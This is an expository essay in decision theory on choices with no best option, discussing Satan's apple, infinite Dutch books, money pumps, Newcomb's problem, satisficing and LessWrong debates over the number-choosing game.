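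Accidents would also defeat the plan. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if Eve has even a 0.0000001 chance of accepting each later slice, independently of the others, she will almost surely accept infinitely many. Binding herself to refuse prevents this only if the binding rules out such accidents. Unlike the accidental stops in the stopping problem, these accidents are ruinous unless their probabilities fall fast enough to have a finite sum.

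### Dutch books with infinitely many bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality, and use this to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that this vulnerability is not a sign of irrationality when the Dutch book contains infinitely many bets.

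In one of their examples, God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel considers all of them equally likely. Satan offers one bet for each planet. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ. Gabriel thinks the chance of losing any one bet is infinitesimal, so every bet looks favourable. But if Gabriel accepts them all, he loses $2 on exactly one bet and wins less than $1 in total on the others.

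A diffuse charge over the planets, like the one for drawing a stopping time, approximates Gabriel's beliefs. With such a charge, the first n bets have an expected value of 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, the same number as the utility of Eve's first n slices, but all the bets together have an expected value of −1 dollar. So Gabriel, like Eve, gains from each further bet while the total stays finite, has no best set of bets, and loses by accepting them all.

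They think the best argument that a Dutch book reveals irrationality is that anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable, despite seeing that it guarantees a loss. Eve's case shows that this commitment does not hold for infinite packages. Each slice is worth adding to any others she takes, yet taking the whole apple is a disaster. An infinite Dutch book therefore does not show that Gabriel's probabilities are irrational, and similar examples with unbounded stakes do not show that utility must be bounded. Neither result gives a positive reason to adopt such probabilities or utilities, and arguments from Dutch books with finitely many bets are unaffected.

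Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, proposes conditions under which an agent should judge choices separately, maximising expected utility at every step. Two of them are that the choices concern independent events and that the overall outcome is just the sum of the separate outcomes. Satan's apple violates the second, because expulsion depends on the whole set of slices eaten. Gabriel's bets violate independence, because God picks only one planet. Pruss gives a counterexample with unbounded utility and admits that such a complex principle may seem ad hoc.

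Judging single acts and judging whole policies give the same answer in one simple case with bounded utility. Suppose that each choice adds an amount of utility that does not depend on the other choices, and that the largest possible amounts have a finite sum. Then choosing the option that adds the most utility every time is a best policy. If Eve did not risk expulsion, her problem would be of this kind, and she should take the whole apple.

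### Meacham's objection

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence of standard decision theory the Binding Principle. Under this principle, if a decision rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the rule. Arntzenius and colleagues did not state the principle in their paper but confirmed to Meacham that they held it. "Binding" means having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan. It cannot mean willpower alone, because an agent that always follows standard decision theory could not carry out a plan that violates it.

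Meacham objects that the principle has surprising effects elsewhere, for example in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is in them, and usually get $1,000. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually get $1,000,000. They can then argue that this difference in winnings counts against causal decision theory.

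Arntzenius answered in 2008 with a case in which causal decision theorists end up richer. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win.

If the predictor announces a win, an evidential decision theorist compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees, and picks the Red Sox. If the predictor announces a loss, they still pick the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2 on the Yankees. Over ten bets, they win once and lose nine times on average, for a total of $2 − $9 = −$7. Causal decision theorists ignore the announcement because it has no effect on the game. They always bet on the Yankees, and their expected total over ten bets is $9 − $2 = $7.

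Arntzenius gave this answer in defence of causal decision theory, but it fails under the Binding Principle, which he and his colleagues use to defend the same theory in Eden. Evidential decision theorists who could bind themselves before the announcements would commit to the Yankees and also expect $7. They lose only because they cannot bind themselves, so by the principle their loss does not count against their theory. Causal decision theorists cannot use the same defence in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before they were born, because nothing they bind themselves to can affect it.

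This surprising consequence does not refute the principle, since someone could accept it and become an evidential decision theorist. Meacham argues more directly that letting the agent bind itself changes the problem. If a rule gives a bad result in the original problem, pointing out that the agent would have done well with more options does not defend the rule. The agent would also avoid many bad results if it knew everything, but nobody excuses a rule's failures on that ground.

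Meacham does accept a weaker principle, on which a bad result doesn't count against a rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules can avoid expulsion without it. Meacham's example is "cohesive" decision theory, which ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and utilities and requires whatever act the best strategy prescribes. An agent that follows this rule acts as it would have bound itself to act.

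Meacham concedes that the rule has drawbacks. Under it, an alcoholic who would probably start drinking at a bar should go there anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential form of the rule requires the agent to leave behind $1,000 that is in plain sight.

It also does not reliably keep Eve in Eden. Because there is no best strategy, Meacham allows any strategy within some tiny distance of the supremum. If that distance is 0.001, Eve may follow a strategy of taking only the first ten slices, or only the first eleven, or only the first twelve, and so on. She may therefore take slice 11 because one allowed strategy includes it, then slice 12 because another does, and continue forever. Meacham notes that the rule permits Eve to stop but does not oblige her to. Theories that give weight to an agent's earlier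 plans, such as those of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, can oblige her to stop if she planned to. When many policies are nearly best, an agent therefore has to keep to the policy it picked as well as evaluate whole policies.

### Climbing back to the start

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean who charges for every exchange can repeatedly lead this person back to the first contract, with less money each time. Philosophers use such money pumps to argue that rational preferences are never cyclic.

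Eve's preferences come from a utility function, so they contain no cycle of this kind. But *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* finds something very similar in them. Taking all the slices is worse than taking only the first, which is worse than taking the first two, and so on. These increasingly good options converge to taking all the slices, which is worse than any of them. "Never stop" is in the same position in the stopping problem. An upper semicontinuous utility function would rule out both cases.

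A money pump can exploit Eve as well. Suppose she starts with the whole apple and expulsion, worth −9, and may pay to exchange this for the first slice alone, then for the first two slices, and so on. The nth exchange costs 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. From the second exchange on, this is half of what she gains. She accepts every exchange, and the fees add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. If the result of all the exchanges is the limit of their results, she ends up with the whole apple and expulsion again, having paid half a unit.

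Bartha, Barker and Hájek see no obvious defect in preferences like Eve's. They conclude that if neither binding nor reflection on one's own choices solves the problem, money-pump arguments are invalid, because an agent can be open to a money pump without being irrational.

### Can Eve deliberate her way out?

In one kind of reflection, Eve treats her choices as evidence about herself. In the version where a refusal is final and only taking every slice leads to expulsion, suppose she gives a probability of 0.001 to taking them all, and otherwise expects to take exactly n slices with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each slice she takes is further evidence that she will take them all. Given that she takes slice 4, the probability that she will take them all is about 0.8%, and taking it has an expected utility of about 0.879, against 0.875 for refusing. Given that she takes slice 5, the probability is about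 1.6%, and taking it has an expected utility of about 0.82, against 0.9375 for refusing. She therefore stops after four slices.

But Eve can work this out beforehand. If she is certain to refuse slice 5, her probability of taking every slice is 0, so the danger that made her refuse disappears.

Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberative dynamics lets an agent take such feedback into account. An undecided agent assigns probabilities to its own acts. As *Dynamic deliberation* (1993) describes, the agent then raises the total probability of the acts that look better than its present state of indecision. This may change how good the acts look, so the agent adjusts the probabilities again. Deliberation is in equilibrium when further adjustment would leave the probabilities unchanged.

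Bartha, Barker and Hájek apply this to the simplified apple and prove that in every equilibrium, Eve's probability of taking each slice, if she gets that far, is 0 or 1. To see why, suppose first that her chances of refusing the successive slices add up to infinity. She is then sure to refuse eventually, so taking looks better at every slice, and any probability between 0 and 1 rises. Suppose instead that the chances of refusing have a finite sum. Once she has taken enough slices, she is then almost certain to take all the rest, so refusing looks better, and any later probability below 1 but above 0 falls. In both cases, deliberation comes to rest only at the extremes. (If all the later probabilities are already 1, the same comparison moves any earlier one that is still in between.)

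The rule they use never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so every assignment of only 0s and 1s is an equilibrium, including the one in which Eve takes everything. Otherwise, the result of deliberation depends on the starting probabilities. If Eve begins with a probability of 1/2 of taking each slice, she is sure to refuse one eventually, so all the probabilities rise. The gain from slice n is of the order of 1/2ⁿ, so the probabilities for distant slices hardly move, and after any finite number of adjustments she is still sure to refuse a slice eventually. Her expected utility climbs towards 1. But every probability also tends to 1, and in the limit she takes every slice and gets −9, the same drop at the limit as in her original problem.

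### Whether the pump shows anything about Eve

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, calls the conclusion about money pumps an overreaction and distinguishes compact sets of options from others. If an agent can compare any two options and its preferences are transitive, every infinite compact set has a best option exactly when the limit of a sequence of better and better options is always better than every option in the sequence. This condition is necessary because the sequence and its limit together form a compact set. Each member of the sequence is worse than the next, so only the limit can be best.

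Kowalczyk also constructs a pump that needs only finitely many exchanges. In the stopping problem, the pump lets the agent bind itself to a stopping step, then offers to switch it to the next step for a price of half the gain. An agent that accepts pays for a step it could have picked for free at the start, whichever step it first chose. For example, an agent that picks step 10 and accepts the offer ends up with about 0.905, but it would have had about 0.909 if it had picked step 11 at the start.

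The same pump works in the number-naming game, where the agent's only preference is for more utility over less. Kowalczyk blames the set of options, which is not compact, but thinks a money pump can still show that the preferences are at fault when the set is compact.

How to classify Satan's apple depends on the details. If Eve suddenly vanishes from Eden after taking infinitely many slices, the outcomes of taking more and more slices do not converge to her vanishing, so her set of outcomes is arguably not compact. Kowalczyk also describes a version in which each slice brings forward the time she must leave, to half an hour after the last offer, then a quarter of an hour and so on, so the outcomes do converge to expulsion. But this Eve will give up nearly all her remaining time in Eden for a sliver of apple, and nearly all the apple for a moment in Eden, and Kowalczyk is willing to call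 her unreasonable.

This second Eve has stranger preferences than the original one, who could take a million slices and stay in Eden forever. The verdict on the stopping problem also depends on how we measure closeness. If we compare the policies themselves, "stop at step n" converges to "never stop" as n grows, and the fault lies in the agent's preferences. Measured by payoff, the policies do not converge to "never stop", because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on do not approach 0, and the fault lies in the set of options. The agent has the same preferences on both descriptions, so it is hard to see how the choice between them could settle whether the agent is rational.

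Kowalczyk's defence of the ordinary money pump is stronger. Going from A to B to C and back to A takes three exchanges, so an agent can object to money pumps that need infinitely many options without objecting to this one. Arntzenius and colleagues restricted their conclusion about Dutch books in the same way.

### What would decide the question

The advisors in their cubicles are a good model of Eve only if her successive selves are related as different people are. Hedden defends this view for the purposes of rational evaluation in *Time-slice rationality*, holding that the person at a moment is rational or irrational, not the person over time. If so, Eve's expulsion is like the collapse of a fishery in which every crew has good reason to catch one more fish. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* finds compelling reasons for and against this view. Someone who trades a banana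 for an apple and then trades back has done badly over time, but it isn't obvious which requirement they violated at any one moment.

Much also depends on whether forming a plan fixes the agent's later choices. If it does, both sides can recommend forming the plan, because doing so is a single act with excellent effects. If it doesn't, those who judge whole policies must explain why Eve should refuse a slice that she knows would do her good. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people confuse intentions with commitments, and so follow earlier plans without the benefit of commitment, since they could always have decided otherwise. Whether an agent can bind itself is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a weak-willed person and a machine running a fixed program.

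When agents cannot bind themselves, the stopping problem is harder than Satan's apple for those who judge single acts. In Satan's apple, they can tell Eve what to do, even if the advice ruins her. In the stopping problem, whether an agent should stop at step 101 depends on what it will do later, and no prediction of its choices is consistent with its always choosing the best act. Those who judge policies can recommend stopping at step 101, but they could equally have recommended step 102, which is worth slightly more. They still need a reason for the agent to stop at step 101 when it gets there instead of going on to step 102.

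## Whether there must be a rational choice where no option is best

An agent that stops at step 101 of the stopping problem had a better option. John Pollock raised the same difficulty in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints, Pollock asks when we should drink it. The wine will always be better tomorrow, but someone who always waits never drinks any.

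The puzzle suggests an argument that no choice is rational:

1. It is irrational to take an option that one knows to be worse than another available option.
2. In the stopping problem, every option is worse than another available option, and the agent knows it.
3. Therefore every choice in the stopping problem is irrational.

The options here are whole policies, and we can assume the agent will keep to whichever one it picks, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent being unable to commit. Nor can the agent avoid choosing by refusing to pick a policy, because if it lets the steps go by, it is following the policy of never stopping.

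### Accepting the dilemma

According to Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that an agent with no optimal option is certain to choose irrationally. This would make the stopping problem a rational dilemma, in which the agent acts irrationally whatever it does. Many practical dilemmas result from an earlier mistake, such as promising the same evening to two people, but an agent can face the stopping problem without having done anything wrong.

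When we call a choice irrational, we usually imply that the agent could have done better by its own standards and could have avoided the criticism. In the stopping problem, an agent that stops at step 101 could have done better, but any other policy would have been open to the same criticism. Sorensen's view is plausible if falling short of an available alternative is enough for irrationality, but implausible if rationality can only require what an agent is able to do.

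Someone who accepts the dilemma also needs advice for the agent. If we can conclude only that stopping at step 2 and stopping at step 1,000,000 are both irrational, the agent has no reason to prefer a utility of 0.999999 to one of 0.5. Sorensen's defenders can add that some irrational choices are worse than others. But then the verdict that every choice is irrational gives the agent no guidance beyond that comparison.

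### Whether a bound on utility makes a difference

In *The Number Choosing Game*, the LessWrong user casebash (2016) used similar reasoning to argue that no agent is perfectly rational. A player names any finite number and receives that much utility, and a device makes up for the effort of saying long numbers. An agent that names x + 1 is more rational than an otherwise identical agent that names x, so for every agent there is a more rational one.

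Utility is unbounded in this game, and one reader thought this caused the problem. casebash replied with a bounded version, much like the number-naming game, in which the player may name any number below 100 but not 100 itself. Pollock's puzzle works whether or not utility is bounded, since a wine can improve forever without its quality ever passing some limit. The argument only requires that each option be worse than some other option, even if only slightly.

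The bound does limit how much the player can lose. In the original game, someone who names a million could have named a billion, and whatever number the player names, there is no limit to how much more they could have had. In the bounded game, someone who says 99.9 misses out on less than 0.1.

A bound on utility also limits the risks the player has reason to take. In another of casebash's games, a player starts with 100 units of utility and may flip a coin any number of times. Heads triples the player's utility, and tails reduces it to zero. Each planned flip multiplies expected utility by 1.5, so a plan to flip ten times has an expected utility of about 5,767, but it leaves the player with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. A policy with an expected utility near the top of a bounded scale can't carry such a risk. If no outcome is worth more than 1 and a policy has an expected utility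 above 0.999, its average shortfall from 1 is below 0.001, so the chance of ending up at 0.9 or lower is below 1%.

If the player in the bounded game has to say the number digit by digit and gets nothing before finishing, repeating "nine" is equivalent to waiting in the stopping problem. In the discussion of *The Number Choosing Game*, one commenter defended the player who never finishes, arguing that because time never ends in this game, the player never loses and could stop at any moment and beat everyone who stopped earlier. Another commenter, Slider, answered with the example of a trader who wants wine and makes money by dealing in wheat, but has to hand in the wheat licence to buy wine. A trader who never gives up the licence can always afford more wine than those who did, but never has any. Slider is right. Never finishing has a utility of 0 even if there is never a moment when someone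 could add up the score, so it is no exception to the claim that every option is worse than some other option.

### Options that nothing beats

Perhaps rationality requires only choosing an option that no other option beats, rather than choosing the best one. The two requirements differ when an agent can't compare some of its options. Suppose someone cannot rank a well-paid job against one with more free time, but prefers both to unemployment. If a best option must be at least as good as every other, neither job is best. But no option beats either job, so it seems rational to take either.

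This does not help in the stopping problem, because expected utility ranks every pair of policies. If no policy beats π, every other policy is therefore either worse than π or equally good, which makes π best. The stopping problem has no best policy, so it has no unbeaten one either.

Suppose the agent in the stopping problem may take a painting instead, and cannot rank the painting against any of the payoffs. Every policy is beaten by another policy, but nothing beats the painting. An agent that had to choose an unbeaten option would therefore have to take the painting, which is strange because it doesn't prefer the painting to anything.

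Slider suggested requiring a perfect agent to take an unbeaten option only when there is one. This rejects the premise that it is always irrational to take a worse option, because the requirement doesn't apply when every option has a better alternative. But it permits too much, since it allows the agent in the stopping problem to wait forever. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, notes a similar problem with the rule "choose the best option". In Muñoz's example, one can set a dial to any number from 0 to 1. Both ends cause a disaster, and in between, higher settings have better results. No setting is best, so the rule doesn't apply and can't even rule out the two ends.

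We can repair the rule without mentioning a best option by saying that an agent ought to do something if some way of doing it is better than every way of not doing it. Setting the dial to 0.5 is better than setting it to 0 or 1, so the agent ought to avoid both ends. But 0.95 is better than every setting up to 0.9, so the agent also ought to go above 0.9, and likewise above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. It can meet any finite number of these requirements together, but it cannot meet them all and also stay below 1. The repaired rule therefore brings back the dilemma. Muñoz quotes Christoph Fehige's remark that no account of cases without a best option is flawless.

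A finite set can also lack an unbeaten option if the ranking is circular, like the preferences that money pumps exploit. Muñoz imagines 26 charities ranked this way but suspects, like many philosophers, that such a ranking is impossible. The dilemma about the dial doesn't depend on a circular ranking, because every move to a better setting is a lasting gain.

### Settling for what is good enough

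Economists use "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. They usually assume that a satisficer who already has several good options will take the best of them. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argues that one can rationally turn down even an available better option for one that is good enough. If he is right, the argument's first premise is false even in ordinary choices.

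In one of Slote's examples, an office worker turns down a free afternoon snack that he would enjoy, because he is fine as he is. In another, the hero of a fairy tale has a single wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably. A third example is close to the stopping problem. A man selling his house receives a firm offer at a good price, and the buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days. He would lose nothing by waiting and might get a higher offer, but he accepts at once.

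The fairy-tale wish resembles the number-choosing game, as Slote notices in a footnote. Someone who may wish for any sum of money, and doesn't know how much good more would do, can hardly find the best wish. Slote infers that in such situations we are all satisficers.

Philip Pettit objects that a satisficer has a reason to take what is good enough, but no reason to take it over something better. Slote replies that a rational choice doesn't always need such a reason. Arthur Balfour is said to have spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left or the right staircase to a party, when he could have taken either. Slote adds that moderate people do have a reason to refuse great wealth, namely that it is much more than they need or care about.

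Neither reply applies to the stopping problem. Balfour's staircases were equally good, whereas stopping at step 102 is better than stopping at step 101. Slote distinguishes what is good for people from what they want, and the man who sells his house at once gives up a good that he doesn't want. But in the stopping problem, utility represents the agent's preferences, so an agent that didn't care about the gain from waiting would have a different utility function. The man selling his house may well be maximising utility in this sense.

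Slote also answers a charge of weakness of will. On Donald Davidson's account, weak-willed people intentionally do one thing while believing that it would be better to do another. Slote replies that even if moderate wealth is a worse result than great wealth, choosing it may not be a worse act. An agent that stops at step 101 could give the same defence. But expected utility theory evaluates acts by their possible results, so anyone who uses this defence has to give up part of the theory.

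Tucker offers a narrower defence by distinguishing two ways of knowingly taking less than the best. Satisficers aim at a certain amount of some good for its own sake and don't want as much as they can get. "Motivated submaximizers" do want as much as possible, but accept less because of some other consideration, such as another person's rights. Tucker counts the lack of a best option among these considerations. Suppose a genie offers you any degree of well-being, with no maximum. Tucker reports that Pollock, Slote, David Schmidtz and Bruce Langtry think you can rationally pick some very high degree. One can agree with them and still think it irrational for the man to sell his house at once. On this view, taking the worse of two options is irrational in ordinary choices, but not always where no option is best.

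It is less clear how the lack of a best option could justify a particular choice. Tucker sets out a common objection to satisficing, which says that we always have a reason to choose a better option over a worse one, and may choose the worse one only if another consideration counts against that reason. At step 101, the gain of about 0.0001 is a reason to wait once more. The lack of a best policy doesn't count against waiting, since it applies just as much to stopping at step 102. It shows only that no agent can act on every reason of this kind. The narrower defence therefore succeeds only if an agent doesn't have to justify its choice against each alternative separately.

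A common view in ethics is that an act can be permissible even though a better one is available. In another of Muñoz's examples, you can set a dial to any number x above 0 and up to 1. You then suffer x days of serious pain and spare a stranger 2x days of worse pain. Higher settings are better, but Muñoz thinks every setting is permissible because you have a right not to suffer. The agent in the stopping problem has no competing consideration of this kind.

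A similar dispute concerns God. For any world God could create, there might be a better one that God could create instead, and some philosophers argue from this that no perfect creator exists. In *Can God Satisfice?*, Kraay (2013) finds that several critics of this argument, and of two other arguments for atheism, use the same strategy. They accept that God cannot or need not achieve the best outcome, but say that God can and must achieve one that is good enough. An all-powerful creator has unlimited memory and loses nothing by waiting, so these critics can't use such limits to explain why God would accept less than the best.

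### What could fix the margin

An agent that settles for an ε-optimal policy needs some standard for choosing ε. The man selling his house can consider what he paid for it, what similar houses sell for, and what houses cost in the place he is moving to. The agent in the stopping problem knows only that it can get as close to 1 as it likes.

The choice of ε has no best option either. If the agent stops at the first step within ε of the supremum, halving ε always makes it stop later and get more. This is almost the same as the game in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* that pays 1 − r for naming r. If the agent picks ε by first deciding how close to ideal its margin has to be, it faces the problem again. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses a regress of this kind for agents with limited minds. To take its limits into account, such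 an agent has to decide how to decide, which is a further decision problem, and so on. In the stopping problem, even an agent with unlimited powers of thought faces a regress.

The agent could avoid this problem by ignoring very small differences. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an agent with only finitely many levels of utility has no trouble with the 1 − r game, but then described a game that is harder for such an agent. The player names a number n, goes to Hell with probability 1/n, and otherwise goes to Heaven. If Hell is worth 0 and Heaven 1, naming n has an expected utility of 1 − 1/n, as in the stopping problem. Having finitely many levels of utility doesn't help here, because the game has only two outcomes. The agent would also have to ignore small differences in probability, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

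This game suggests a way to make sense of ε. Stopping at step 1,000 has the same expected utility as a gamble that gives utility 0 with probability 0.001 and utility 1 otherwise. An agent that ignores risks of that size in the rest of its life would be consistent in ignoring this one. But people usually ignore small risks because avoiding them takes effort, and waiting in the stopping problem takes none.

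The agent doesn't have to finish the regress before acting. Another commenter would play Armstrong's game by naming the reciprocal of an unimaginably large number, then take the utility and move on. Nothing shows that this number is the right one, but a better answer would have gained the player at most a minute amount. In the unbounded game, a player who chose this casually would give up an unlimited amount of utility.

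### When waiting has a cost

The stopping problem can have a best policy if there is a penalty for waiting. Suppose the penalty is c per step, so stopping at step n gives 1 − 1/n − cn. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 then adds 1/(n(n + 1)) and subtracts c, so it is worthwhile as long as n(n + 1) is below 1/c. If c = 0.0001, this limit is 10,000. Since 99 · 100 = 9,900 and 100 · 101 = 10,100, the agent should wait at step 99 and stop at step 100, which gives 0.98.

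| Cost per step | Best step at which to stop | Reward for stopping | Total cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 0 | None | | | |

If thinking itself reduces utility, the regress about ε can end in the same way. Once further thought about the margin would lose more utility than a better margin could gain, the agent should stop thinking and act. It would still have to recognise that point without much further thought.

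A penalty for waiting doesn't always ensure that there is a best step at which to stop. If the penalty for each wait is half of what the wait gains, stopping at step n gives ½(1 − 1/n). A later step is still always better, and no step reaches the supremum of ½. Penalties guarantee a best step only if they eventually are at least as large as the gains from waiting.

Several commenters on *The Number Choosing Game* thought that the puzzle disappears once costs are included. One of them, OrphanWilde, said the game seems strange because our brains always take costs into account and the game has none. A lawyer offered negotiation as a realistic case, since a more aggressive demand may bring a better deal and it is hard to say where to stop. Another commenter replied that negotiation does have a best strategy, because an excessive demand may end the talks. The hard part is estimating the probabilities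 and utilities. The original post also grants that there is a best number to name in our universe, where speaking takes time and lives are finite.

These replies, like those that appeal to an agent's finite memory, deny that every option is worse than some other option. They explain why people rarely meet the puzzle, but they replace it with a different problem. An agent that loses 0.0001 with each step has a different utility function from one that loses nothing by waiting, and casebash's device is designed to cancel such losses. We can't work out what the second agent should do by making the loss per step, c, very small either, because the best policies converge to never stopping as c shrinks towards 0, as they do when a discount factor approaches 1.

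One could restrict decision theory to agents that have finitely many options or that lose something by waiting. Arntzenius and colleagues consider a similar restriction, a ban on infinitely many options or on unbounded utilities, for a family of infinite puzzles including Pollock's wine. They regard it as a last resort because it seems ad hoc and ignores what the puzzles have in common. The same objection applies to excluding agents that lose nothing by waiting. Such agents aren't incoherent, and a general theory of rational choice ought to apply to them.

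### Better and worse choices without a best one

The commenter Vaniver compared the number-choosing game to linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a quantity under constraints. Such a problem may have no solution that meets the constraints, have an optimum, or allow ever larger values. Vaniver thought a rational agent should recognise that casebash's games have no solution, say why, and move on. Another commenter, Silver_Swift, objected that the agent still has to name a number. Richard Kennaway replied that nobody has to, because the situation isn't real.

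Silver_Swift has the stronger argument in this exchange. "There is none" correctly answers the question of which policy is best, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. An agent that reports that the stopping problem has no solution and then does nothing gets 0.

Others objected to the definition of rationality. According to dxu, casebash begs the question by equating rationality with maximising utility and then describing a world without a maximum. Another commenter, gjm, agreed that no agent can be perfectly rational if that means always taking the optimal action, but saw no reason to adopt this definition. Gjm argued that we can still call one course of action more rational than another, even when none is most rational. Casebash accepted the point about comparisons, but still thought of a perfectly rational agent as one that no other agent surpasses.

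If rationality comes in degrees, a choice can be less rational than an available alternative without being irrational. The first premise of the dilemma argument then fails, but we can keep the plausible idea behind it, that a worse policy is a less rational choice. A commenter remarked that the same argument would also rule out a perfect shot-putter or map-maker. Nobody concludes that every map is bad because a more accurate one is always possible. On the comparative view, never stopping ranks last, tied with stopping at step 1, so the agent also has the advice that was missing from Slider's conditional requirement.

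This view leaves open where irrationality begins. Casebash thought there was no objective line, since someone who names 2 looks foolish, but anyone who names a billion could also have gained vastly more. With bounded utility, the line matters less. Stopping at step 1,000 instead of step 10,000 loses 0.0009 in utility, so two people can disagree about which to choose and still agree that stopping at step 2 is a serious mistake.

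Ranking choices is also easier than ranking agents. Suppose two agents reason in the same way, but one uses a margin of 0.001 and the other 0.0001. The second gets slightly more, so its choice is better. It isn't obvious that the second agent is more rational, because it has no better justification for its margin than the first agent does. So even if there is a series of ever better choices, it takes a further argument to show that there is a series of ever more rational agents, and casebash doesn't give one.

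Another commenter proposed letting the agent answer with a sequence of better and better decisions. A sequence counts as optimal if, for every possible decision, it contains one that is at least as good. For example, "stop at step 10, at step 100, at step 1,000" and so on is optimal. Such a sequence is a complete answer for someone who only gives advice, but an agent that acts on the advice must pick one decision from it, and a later one would have been better.

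In a second post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash concludes that anyone who wants to assume a perfectly rational agent for some class of problems must first prove that such an agent exists for that class. The proof is easy when there are finitely many options with finite utilities. For an agent like AIXI with an infinite lifetime, the proof requires a theorem such as the one for continuous utility functions.
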